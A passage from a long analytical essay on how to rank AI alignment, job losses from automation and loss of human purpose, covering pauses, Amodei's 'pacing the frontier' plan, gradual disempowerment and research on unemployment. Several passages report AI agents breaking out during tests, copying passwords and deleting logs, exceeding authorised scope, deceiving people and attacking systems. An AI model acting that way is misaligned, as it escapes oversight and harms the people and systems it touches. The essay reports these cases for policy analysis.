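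The argument is much stronger for moral error than for unemployment. Dickens added permanent mass unemployment to the list after the first version, *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, and the essay doesn't explain why unemployment should be as hard to solve as an old question in philosophy. Governments already know how to pay benefits and tax property. To do more of either, they need votes in parliament and competent administrators more than research breakthroughs.

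Dickens considers four alternatives to working on each problem directly:

1. Study which kinds of research would help with all the problems at once. He counts his own essay as an example, but thinks such work soon loses value because people eventually have to choose a strategy and follow it.
2. Pause the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to solve both alignment and the other problems.
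3. Build AI of roughly human ability, use it to work on the problems, and build superintelligence only afterwards. This plan probably still needs a pause, and people would have to achieve it before AI began to improve itself very quickly. Dickens expects AI to be better at AI research than at philosophy, so the rapid improvement might come before the answers.
4. Steer superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. Developers would struggle to train it, because experts can tell Kant from an undergraduate but may not be able to tell whether Kant is better than Hume. The AI would also have to act on its conclusions. Moral philosophers nearly all agree that factory farming is wrong, and it continues.

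Dickens prefers the pause, a much broader step than the partial pauses that AI companies announced in 2026. His main reason is that companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the other problems, so he thinks those problems are unlikely to be solved on the current course. He has doubts about the pause too, but chooses it because he doubts the other options more. Countries may fail to agree on a pause, a partial one could be worse than none, and people might not use the extra time well because most of them don't care about problems such as the welfare of AI systems. An aligned superintelligence might even handle these problems better than people would.

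One reader, calebp, replied that if humans can make progress on these problems, human-level AI should be able to as well. calebp also thought that stopping at human-level AI would reduce the danger of misalignment, because developers have better evidence that they can control such systems. Dickens would presumably answer that the time between human-level AI and superintelligence may be too short. His third option depends more on how long that period lasts than on whether AI can do philosophy at all.

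Another reader, who researches inequality and concentrated power, agreed with most of the essay and wanted a global pause. The reader did not know how to help bring one about, but knew of some actions that might reduce inequality. Knowing how to help with one problem and not the other is a sensible reason for a labour economist to ignore Dickens's ranking, even if the ranking is right for a large foundation that could fund a campaign for a pause.

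In the LessWrong discussion of *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, one commenter thought most of the listed problems were solvable, except moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare. Another argued that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the rest, so alignment still comes first. Dickens replied that almost nobody is trying to build an AI that works out what is ethical and then does it, and that an AI that only does what people want wouldn't solve the other problems.

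For economic disruption, a pause would help with time lags but little else. On Clark's forecast, the ministry's five-year programme would finish three years too late, so a three-year pause would let it finish in time. During the pause, companies could still replace workers with the AI they already have, and their owners could still campaign against taxes on their wealth.

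## Trace how each problem affects the others

A ranking treats the three problems as separate, but work on one can make another easier or harder. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He lists what a national security adviser should worry about:

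1. The country may have hostile aims of its own. Amodei calls these "autonomy risks", and they are mostly failures of alignment.
2. Terrorists may use its people to cause destruction.
3. A dictator or a company may use them to seize power.
4. Even a peaceful country may cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in a few hands.
5. The speed of change may do indirect harm, for example by leaving people without a purpose.

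Amodei discusses economic disruption after setting aside the first three risks or assuming they have been solved. This is a sensible way to explain it, because it shows what AI could do to people even if it were safe, but it would be a poor order in which to tackle the risks. Amodei himself concludes that people have to deal with all of them at once, and that measures against one can make another worse. Building AI carefully takes time, which could let authoritarian countries catch up. An overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could produce a surveillance state. And job losses could mean that people have to deal with the other risks amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest.

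### What the links rest on

| Link | How it works | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs to safety | Angry voters make careful regulation harder, or demand more of it | Conjecture |
| AI investment to safety | A government that relies on AI for growth avoids regulating it | Some evidence, but the cause is uncertain |
| Safety to jobs | Employers hand more work to AI agents they can trust | Conjecture that fits the payroll data |
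| Jobs to purpose | People lose status and structure along with their work | Evidence from unemployment, none from permanent automation |
| Jobs to political power | Governments and companies that don't need workers have less reason to serve them | A comparison with oil states, with mixed evidence |
| Purpose to political power | People who have withdrawn from public life are harder to organise | Conjecture |

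Public anger could help or harm safety. The economists' guide links inequality to AI regulation through voting, but it doesn't establish what angry people will vote for. They might demand the rules that safety researchers want, or a ban on data centres that only moves construction abroad. Amodei thinks a backlash could be a useful corrective, but complains that much of it concerns things he doesn't consider real problems, such as data centres' water use. Unemployment hasn't jumped yet, so nobody has seen how voters would react if it did.

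The effect of AI investment on regulation is easier to observe. Amodei notes that data centres account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. He blames this for the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and for the government's opposition to regulating AI. Both behaviours are visible, but the government might oppose regulation anyway because of its rivalry with China.

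If alignment succeeds, job losses may speed up. An insurer won't give its claims to an agent that copies passwords and deletes logs, so unreliable AI keeps some claims handlers in work. Once the insurer can trust the agent, it has much less reason to keep them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly where people hand whole tasks to AI, and better alignment would make that safer. If this is right, a ministry that expects alignment to succeed soon should hurry with income support.

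### How people could lose influence while every AI obeys

Governments and companies serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this need and also weaken the power of votes and purchases. It traces the process through the economy, the state and culture.

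Companies pay wages because they need labour, and they make what ordinary people want because those people spend their wages on it. If AI does the work, most people will have less to spend, and companies will turn to customers who still have money, such as the owners of capital and other companies. A cautious firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to a faster one that doesn't.

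A state needs people to pay taxes and to staff its offices and army, so its rulers have a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Rulers also can't be sure that soldiers will obey an order to fire on a crowd. These restraints weaken if the state can fund itself by taxing AI companies and can use AI police. Amodei similarly fears that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

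Culture has also depended on people, because they pass on its ideas and habits and tend to abandon those that obviously harm them. If AI systems produce most of what people read and keep many of them company, ideas could spread whether or not they are good for anyone. Amodei imagines AI inventing a religion and converting millions of people, or telling them what to do and say at every moment.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses reinforce one another. Rich owners can pay for campaigns against taxes on their wealth, and if those campaigns succeed, the government has less money to help the unemployed. Normally voters can use the state to correct the economy, or protest when the state ignores them. Both become harder if people lose influence over the economy, the state and public debate at the same time.

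A government could stop funding schools without anyone being malicious. Suppose, with invented figures, that schools in the insurer's town cost the government $50 million a year and eventually bring in $70 million a year in taxes on higher wages. A minister who cares only about the budget will fund them. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to $10 million, the same minister could save a net $40 million a year by closing them. Whether the schools stayed open would then depend on the parents' votes and the minister's conscience.

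Amodei accepts the basic argument. He writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and he worries that people are already starting to lose the leverage this gives them. His evidence shows how concentrated wealth has become, but not how much influence everyone else has lost. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, which would be about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote.

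### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the danger with the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil can neglect schools and courts because its income doesn't depend on productive citizens. They expect AI to give governments and companies a similar source of income. They also expect companies to replace their most junior staff first. The payroll data fit this prediction but don't confirm it, since remote work may explain part of the decline.

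Political scientists disagree about whether oil does this. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Perhaps countries with weak institutions are more likely to end up depending on oil.

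Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can withstand the temptation if they are strong before the money arrives. That is a reason to settle taxes and ownership early. But oil states still need teachers, builders and soldiers, so their history doesn't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone. In 1979, a strike by oil workers helped bring down Iran's monarchy despite its oil, and a government wouldn't face that risk if the work were done by AI systems that obeyed their owners.

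### Why an economic problem could become an existential one

An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that most people could lose the means to change their situation even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. People normally recover from a bad policy by voting, striking or buying from someone else, but they would have lost those powers. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI now makes the related point that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it became much more intelligent than people.

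Whether a harm is permanent greatly affects the ranking. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that economic disruption leads to permanent disempowerment, which costs everyone 3 of the 7 points of wellbeing that separate an average life from none. For Americans alive now, with 40 years left, the expected loss is 4.1 billion wellbeing-years. This is nearly twice the loss from the long wave of unemployment, and the same as the expected loss from a 4.3% risk of extinction.

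Counting future generations shrinks the figure for the long wave, but not the 4.3% or the figure for a permanent loss of purpose. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future could therefore dismiss a temporary wave of unemployment and still give high priority to who owns AI.

One good reply to this argument is that votes might protect people who have no work. Pensioners do no paid work, yet many governments treat them well because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, in states that still need those workers, and no democracy has yet had to function with hardly anyone in work.

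Another reply is that aligned AI would help people defend themselves. The former claims handler could ask her own AI system which new laws threaten her and how to organise against them. That would help her, especially early on, but knowing about a threat wouldn't give her the power to strike, and the insurer could afford far more AI than she could. She would be safer if she also owned part of the AI economy. In an economy many times richer, even a small share might give her a good income and some influence as a customer, provided the larger owners couldn't take it away.

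A sceptic could also say that if every AI obeys someone, humans are still in charge. The problem would then be concentrated power, which is bad but leaves the owners free to change course. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could push the owners to hand their decisions to AI too, because anyone who insisted on understanding each decision would fall behind. That pressure depends on how fierce the competition is, and a single dominant company would face little of it.

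People would plausibly lose bargaining power, and Sterri's account of how workers won welfare states gives this some historical support. The claim that they would lose it permanently is conjecture. Even a modest chance of a permanent loss justifies some early work on ownership and taxes, so a funder can act on the argument without believing all of it.

### Slowing AI development to gain time

Slowing AI development could help with all three problems by giving researchers more time for alignment, ministries more time to prepare and people more time to adjust. Dickens favours a full pause for this kind of reason. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the think tank IFP, they asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

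Companies also slowed some of their own work after the break-ins during tests:

- OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.
- Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which NDTV Profit reports came at a "real competitive cost".
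- OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Amodei changed his position during 2026. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought a small slowdown was the most that was possible, if restrictions on chip exports first gave democracies a lead of a few years. But by September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

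Amodei's first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei has unusual access to the technology, but this is a forecast, and the July attack did little economic damage.

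Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company should give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries should then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments should try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order. None of them is a halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

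In that second essay, from November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 85 doesn't help much, he argues, and the driver needs to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. On that assumption, the measures compare as follows:

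| Measure or need | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| A 14-day wait for each of six generations | 12 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for each of six generations | 12 to 18 months |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years |
| Time by which the ministry's programme misses Clark's date | 3 years |

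The totals for the waiting periods are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep improving AI with the previous model while they wait. Anthropic's 14 days are still far shorter than the delay Amodei himself says would make a large difference. The longer wait might reach the lower end of his range, but only if it applied to every leading company.

A slowdown helps some of the three problems more than others. Delaying training gives alignment researchers time before a more dangerous system exists, but employers can keep buying the current one. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect more jobs but do less for safety, because the systems would still exist inside the companies,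 where the agents in July were being tested when they broke out.

So far, the delays have given workers little relief. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models in November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company has since paused the general release of new frontier models, but employers can still use those already released.

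### What a slowdown costs

Slowing AI development to make it safer would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million people die worldwide each year. If a year's delay meant that 1% of them missed a cure, about 620,000 people would die as a result. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.008 percentage points to save as many lives on average. If half of all deaths were preventable, it would have to cut the risk by about 0.4 points. A slowdown that made AI noticeably safer would easily achieve the smaller reduction but might not achieve the larger one.

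Rivals may also continue when one developer slows down. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These restrictions may preserve room to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China to cooperate.

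How long American companies can afford to delay depends on the size of their lead. A six-month delay would leave them in front if they are a year ahead, but behind a rival if they are only three months ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the worry about China is manageable. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, which would show whether Amodei objects to pausing itself or only to pausing alone.

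An agreement also needs a way to check who keeps it. As Tech Trenches points out, no outsider saw Anthropic's original training date, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Embedded evaluators could help, but thezvi reports that AI companies haven't given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Its proposal relies on agreement between companies, and OpenAI hasn't said who would verify it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei wants a law instead.

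An agreement between companies could also create the kind of concentrated power that worries Kulveit and colleagues. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent such concentration. If two or three leading companies set the speed of development for everyone, they could use safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. A government-enforced law would reduce this danger, though large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones.

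Extra time is useful only if people use it. Amodei opposed calls for a pause in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the risks of later models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during its delay. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). These figures show effort, but they don't measure how much safer the next model will be.

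The five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and pacing the frontier. All five concern the safety of AI systems, and none prepares people for losing their jobs. A labour ministry would have to use any slowdown in AI development to do that itself. A one-year slowdown would not help if officials waited a year before starting work on income support.

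## Place purpose after work in the order

A claims handler who loses her job to AI can still teach her daughter to swim, grow vegetables and drive her father to the doctor. A far more advanced AI might do all of that better than she can. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) treats losing paid work and being outperformed in the rest of life as different problems, and they may belong in different places in the order.

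### Shallow and deep redundancy

In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Chace, who writes about AI, says in a review of Bostrom's book that a few jobs might survive for a while because customers want a conscious being to do them. Everyone else could still fill their time by making things, having fun and doing unpaid work they enjoy.

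Deep redundancy takes away the practical point of those activities too. Hammerton (2024), a philosopher who also reviewed *Deep Utopia*, gives some of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they sleep, so nobody would have to go to the gym. AI could add knowledge directly to the brain, so nobody would have to study. A robot might even bring up children better than their parents could.

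Bostrom calls shallow redundancy "relatively superficial" because he thinks a shift to a "leisure culture", in which people learn to enjoy art, sport, nature, games, food and conversation, could solve it. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* lists aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and retired people as groups that already live this way. Deep redundancy is harder to solve because it undermines the hobbies that a leisure culture depends on.

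This is reasonable as a philosophical judgment but a poor guide to priorities. Hammerton finds the case for a leisure culture persuasive, yet expects many readers to see deep redundancy as a low priority at present. He complains that Bostrom never shows in detail how thinking about it would help with today's choices. Chace doubts that we will ever run out of problems, because past solutions have always revealed new ones. Shallow redundancy requires much less technological progress, and on the earliest forecasts it could begin within a few years.

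The leisured groups are also unusual. Aristocrats had wealth and rank, monks have a shared faith and a strict timetable, and athletes have competitions to train for. A basic income gives the claims handler none of these. Bostrom's leisure culture answers what Sterri calls the easy question, what could replace work, but not the hard one of how a town full of former office workers would develop such a culture.

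### What people lose along with a job

The best-known study of a community without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that residents had far more free time, which the researchers called a "tragic gift", but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though borrowing had become free. Women coped somewhat better with the free time because they still had households to run.

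Marienthal's residents were also desperately poor, so the study can't show how they would have lived with a good income. In a later theory, Jahoda tried to separate the loss of work from the loss of income. She argued that a job provides income and five other things that people don't usually take a job to get: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a sense of being useful to others, status, and a push to be active. Hobbies and volunteering can supply some of these, but in her view rarely enough. If she was right, a basic income would replace only one of the six things the claims handler has lost.

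*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies to test the theory. The table shows how many standard deviations unemployed and retired people score below employed people. A gap of 0.94 means about 83% of employed people report more status than the average unemployed person. The last column shows how strongly each item predicts mental health when the other five stay the same.

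| What a job provides | Gap for unemployed people | Gap for retired people | Link to mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough money | 0.73 | No significant gap | 0.195 |
| Sense of being useful | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.160 |
| Structure for the day | 0.59 | No significant gap | 0.149 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.126 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.054 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.026 |

Multiplying each gap by its link to mental health and adding the results gives a rough estimate of the total damage:

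1. For unemployed people, the six items add up to a shortfall in mental health of about 0.46 standard deviations.
2. Money accounts for 0.14 of this. A generous basic income that fixed the money problem and nothing else would leave a shortfall of 0.31, about two thirds of the original.
3. If unemployed people also stopped losing status, because nobody else had a job either, the shortfall would be 0.19.
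4. The same sum for retired people also comes to 0.19.

Retired people have far less social contact and activity than workers, but these have the weakest links to mental health. Retirees keep their money and most of their status, which matter more.

These calculations are valid only if the links are causal, and the studies mostly can't establish that. Depressed people are more likely to lose their jobs and may also see themselves as less useful. The six items together explain only 19% of the differences in mental health between people. Few of the studies included retired people, and all of them come from societies where most adults are expected to work.

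The psychologist David Fryer argued instead that unemployment does its damage mainly by taking away people's control over their lives. Someone who can't plan beyond the next benefit payment can't do much with their free time. Fryer's theory gives more reason for hope about a world without work than Jahoda's does, because a secure basic income would restore much of that control. Paul and colleagues' results fit neither theory perfectly. Money matters more than Jahoda thought, but the other five items still predict mental health when money is taken into account.

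Studies that try to separate lost income from the other effects of unemployment also disagree. *A shorter working week for everyone*, by Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, cites several that attribute a large part of the harm to lost income. It also cites a 1998 study by Winkelmann and Winkelmann, which followed people in Germany over several years and concluded that lost income accounted for the smaller part of the harm.

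### How few hours of work are enough

Kamerāde and colleagues asked how much paid work people need to get its psychological benefits. They used British survey data from 2009 to 2018 on 84,993 people of working age, and compared the same people when they had a job and when they did not. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as temperament. They also adjusted for changes in health and household income.

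A job of eight hours a week or less was enough to help most groups. On a 36-point scale of mental health, men who had been unemployed gained 1.11 points and women 0.93. The average risk of mental health problems fell by 30%, according to the University of Cambridge, where several of the researchers worked. Working longer, up to 48 hours a week, made little further difference.

There were exceptions. Men who had been out of the labour force, for example because of illness or caring for family, showed no significant gain on this scale until they worked more than 32 hours. On a second scale, unemployed women showed no significant gain until they worked more than 20 hours.

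The finding suggests a way to soften the first years of the economic transition. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example employs 200 claims handlers for 40 hours a week, and AI takes over 80% of the work. The remaining 1,600 hours a week could provide 40 full-time jobs or one day of work a week for all 200 people. The government would have to replace the same amount in lost wages either way. But if Kamerāde and colleagues are right, sharing the work would protect the mental health of most of the 200 instead of only 40.

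Sharing the work would cost the insurer more in training and handovers, and people who want longer hours tend to be less happy in jobs with short hours. There is little direct evidence on a cut as large as one to eight hours a week. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of European schemes, found that a cut to between 30 and 35 hours on full pay tends to improve mental health. Most of the schemes covered only a narrow range of occupations, and none tested a cut to eight hours.

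The British results are an even weaker guide once AI can do the last 20% of the work. Somebody who works on Mondays today knows her employer needs her then. If the government paid the insurer to keep her on while AI did the same job better, she would still have colleagues and a timetable, but she might no longer feel useful.

### Money without a job

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional payments. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and paid a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that people with the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?*,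 found that stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these improvements had faded by the second.

In the trial, free money didn't make people idle or lastingly happier. But most participants still had jobs, and the payment was too small to live on and would stop after three years. The trial therefore can't show what happens to people who have enough money for life and no prospect of work.

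Retirement is a closer comparison. Sterri points out that retired people already live on a kind of basic income and report being happier than workers. He thinks this is mainly because their friends have stopped working too, so being out of work is no longer a sign of failure. *Changing Identity* (2014), a German study by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, supports his view. It followed unemployed people into retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but their life satisfaction rose markedly once they counted as retired.

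Sterri also cites the finding that young and old people tend to be happier than those in middle age. This is weak evidence about work, because middle-aged people are also more likely to have teenage children and ailing parents. Retired people can look back with pride on decades of work, unlike a 25-year-old whom no employer has ever needed. Most retired people also chose, or at least expected, to stop working. They still live in a society that runs on other people's labour, and their grandchildren may need their advice about a first job.

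The British and German findings allow a crude check on the half-point loss that the earlier comparison assumed for a country without purpose. After adjusting for household income, Kamerāde and colleagues found that unemployed men who started a job of a few hours gained 0.52 points of life satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 7, or about 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 10. The sums above suggest that about 60% of the loss from being out of work, or just over half a point, would remain if people no longer lost status by it. The assumed half point therefore isn't absurd, but it could still be badly wrong, because the check applies results about mental health to life satisfaction and results about unemployed men to everybody.

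### How much people's identity depends on work

The loss would also fall unevenly. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American employees said their job or career was extremely or very important to their overall identity, while 27% said it mattered little or not at all. People with postgraduate degrees, who often do the kind of office work that AI can take over, were more likely to identify strongly with their work. In another Pew survey that year, 71% of American adults said a job or career they enjoy is extremely or very important for a fulfilling life, compared with 61% who said the same of close friends.

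Such answers show how much people might miss at first. They are much less useful for predicting how the respondents' children would feel, because the respondents live in a society where strangers ask each other what they do for a living. Few of them will have known a respectable way of life for healthy adults that doesn't include a job or a family to look after.

Paul and colleagues' figures for students and homemakers suggest that other ways of life can provide the non-financial benefits of a job. Students reported only slightly less of the five benefits than employed people, and homemakers didn't differ significantly from them. A university sets deadlines, provides company and gives students some standing, and something similar might suit the claims handler. But Paul and colleagues suspect that both groups still get some of these benefits through their ties to paid work. Students are preparing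 for jobs, and many homemakers are on leave from one. Nobody knows how many adults would keep studying hard if it couldn't lead to a job.

### When human effort has no practical use

Studies of unemployment and retirement provide almost no evidence about deep redundancy, because their participants could still do useful things for themselves and others. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to the exoskeleton that gives an insect its shape. People get up because they have to earn money, cook or take a child to school. He asks what would give their lives structure if they never had to do anything.

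Bostrom's answer starts with pleasure, since life could contain far more of it than it does now. He adds that people could take this pleasure in beautiful or true things instead of just feeling it. They could also have "artificial purpose", which means choosing a goal that allows only certain methods. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole with a club, so carrying it there by hand would not count. Similarly, people could decide to climb a mountain on foot even though a machine could put them on the summit.

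Some people also want their efforts to make a difference to somebody else. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a suggestion of Bostrom's that one person arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has a real reason to succeed. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and rightly so, because the sadness exists only to give the climber something to do. Bostrom's better examples are customs that people can't delegate to a robot, such as remembering a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

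Astral Codex Ten doubts that even sport and religion would survive as sources of purpose. If scientists could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift from her genes and training, a contest would hold little excitement. If a superintelligence could settle which religion is true, worship might come to feel like filling in a tax return. Bostrom briefly mentions one way out, which is to have places without the technology, where a climber who falls can die. Society would then have to decide whether to rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse and changes her mind.

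Philosophers also disagree about whether such lives would be meaningful. Hammerton explains that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which nobody could do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that this view is plausible but doesn't properly defend it against rival theories. Bostrom also doesn't explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. There is therefore no agreed way to tell whether the best life available would be wonderful or hollow.

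### Leaving purpose until last

The simplest argument for putting purpose last is that people need to be alive and able to pay the rent before they can worry about purpose. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* puts human purpose at the end of its final group of risks. He hopes that if AI is safe and works on people's behalf, it can help them anticipate and prevent such problems.

Amodei also thinks people can adapt. He calls purpose "a matter of attitude", because people don't have to be the best in the world at something to find meaning in it. They can find it in stories and projects they love, as long as they stop measuring their worth by what they earn. Chess players already find meaning in a game they can't be the best at. Millions of people still play, even though computers have beaten the top players for decades.

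A change of attitude would help the claims handler with only some of her losses. She can decide that her pay was never a measure of her worth, but that won't replace her colleagues, and her neighbours' respect depends on their attitudes as well as hers. Jahoda thought most people also find it hard to structure their own time, because institutions have done it for them since nursery school. Amodei partly accepts this. He calls the change a transition that society has to make and warns that it may go badly.

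It is unclear from history whether people would adapt. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would soon hardly need to work, and worried that they had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then. They have used most of the productivity gains to consume more, often to keep up with their neighbours. No large society has yet had to adapt to the amount of leisure Keynes had in mind.

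The argument that purpose can wait because survival and income come first is also weaker than it looks, since something people need later can still require early work. As with the jobs programme, a 10% chance of catastrophe is hardly a reason to stop preparing. The stronger reason to wait is that most leisure habits pass the test for deferral.

### Working on purpose alongside the economic problem

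People start to lose purpose when AI takes the first jobs, long before it takes most of them. The loss for each person may be greatest at that early stage. In the calculations above, someone with a secure income who has lost status is 0.31 standard deviations worse off, compared with 0.19 for someone in a society where hardly anyone works. The claims handler who loses her job in 2028 has to explain herself to neighbours who still have theirs, but her daughter might not have to if few people are working by then.

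Decisions about income support will also affect purpose, whether or not anyone plans for it. Sterri notes that many people find it demeaning to receive welfare. A payment that goes only to people who can prove that no employer wants them will probably feel worse than one that goes to everyone. A ministry with room for one bill doesn't need a second bill to deal with this. It could write the following into its law on income support:

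- Employers may reduce everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of the staff, and the state makes up part of the lost pay.
- People may study, volunteer or care for a relative without losing their payments.
- Everyone receives the basic payment in the same way, including people who still have jobs.

The last of these costs much more than paying only the unemployed, at least before the government recovers some of the money in tax. The other two are fairly cheap to add while officials are drafting the law, and harder to add once the payment system is running.

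Another reason to start early is that, according to The Independent, preparing people for a life of leisure would mean uprooting the entire school curriculum. Schools could therefore begin with changes that would be useful whether or not people have paid work.

If governments are asked to provide purpose, officials could decide that recipients need structure and make them do pointless work for their money, such as sweeping streets that are already clean. This would give them a timetable and some company, but little status and no sense of being useful, and it would take away the control that Fryer thought mattered most. Governments can avoid this by providing places to study, volunteer and meet while keeping the payment unconditional. A free society has to accept that some people will then do very little with their time.

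### Letting purpose guide everything else

One could also argue that purpose should come first, because people can't sensibly shape AI or the economy without knowing what they want from life. Danaher's (2019) *Automation and Utopia*, a book on human flourishing without work, gives the best basis for this view. He thinks most work is bad for most people, in ways they don't always notice, and that society should hurry to automate it. But he thinks automating the rest of life is dangerous, because machines could block people's achievements, distract and manipulate them, make the world harder to understand, and leave them passively receiving whatever the machines provide.

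If Danaher is right, it matters a great deal which activities AI takes over. An AI system that processes insurance claims would do what he wants from automation, but one that plans a couple's wedding, writes their vows and chooses their friends would not. Danaher considers two ways for people to keep a role. They could merge with machines and remain capable in the real world or, as he prefers, spend more of their lives in virtual worlds with challenges made for humans. He argues that humanity should organise itself around large utopian projects of this kind. The two plans need different technology, so a society that wanted one would have to choose early.

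The British data only partly support Danaher's view that work is bad for people. If wellbeing hardly differs between a job of eight hours a week and one of 48, most people could lose four fifths of their working week without much harm. But the first eight hours seem to help, which is hard to explain if work is simply bad for people. Danaher could answer that those hours help only because society treats people without jobs so badly, and the German study of retirement gives that answer some support.

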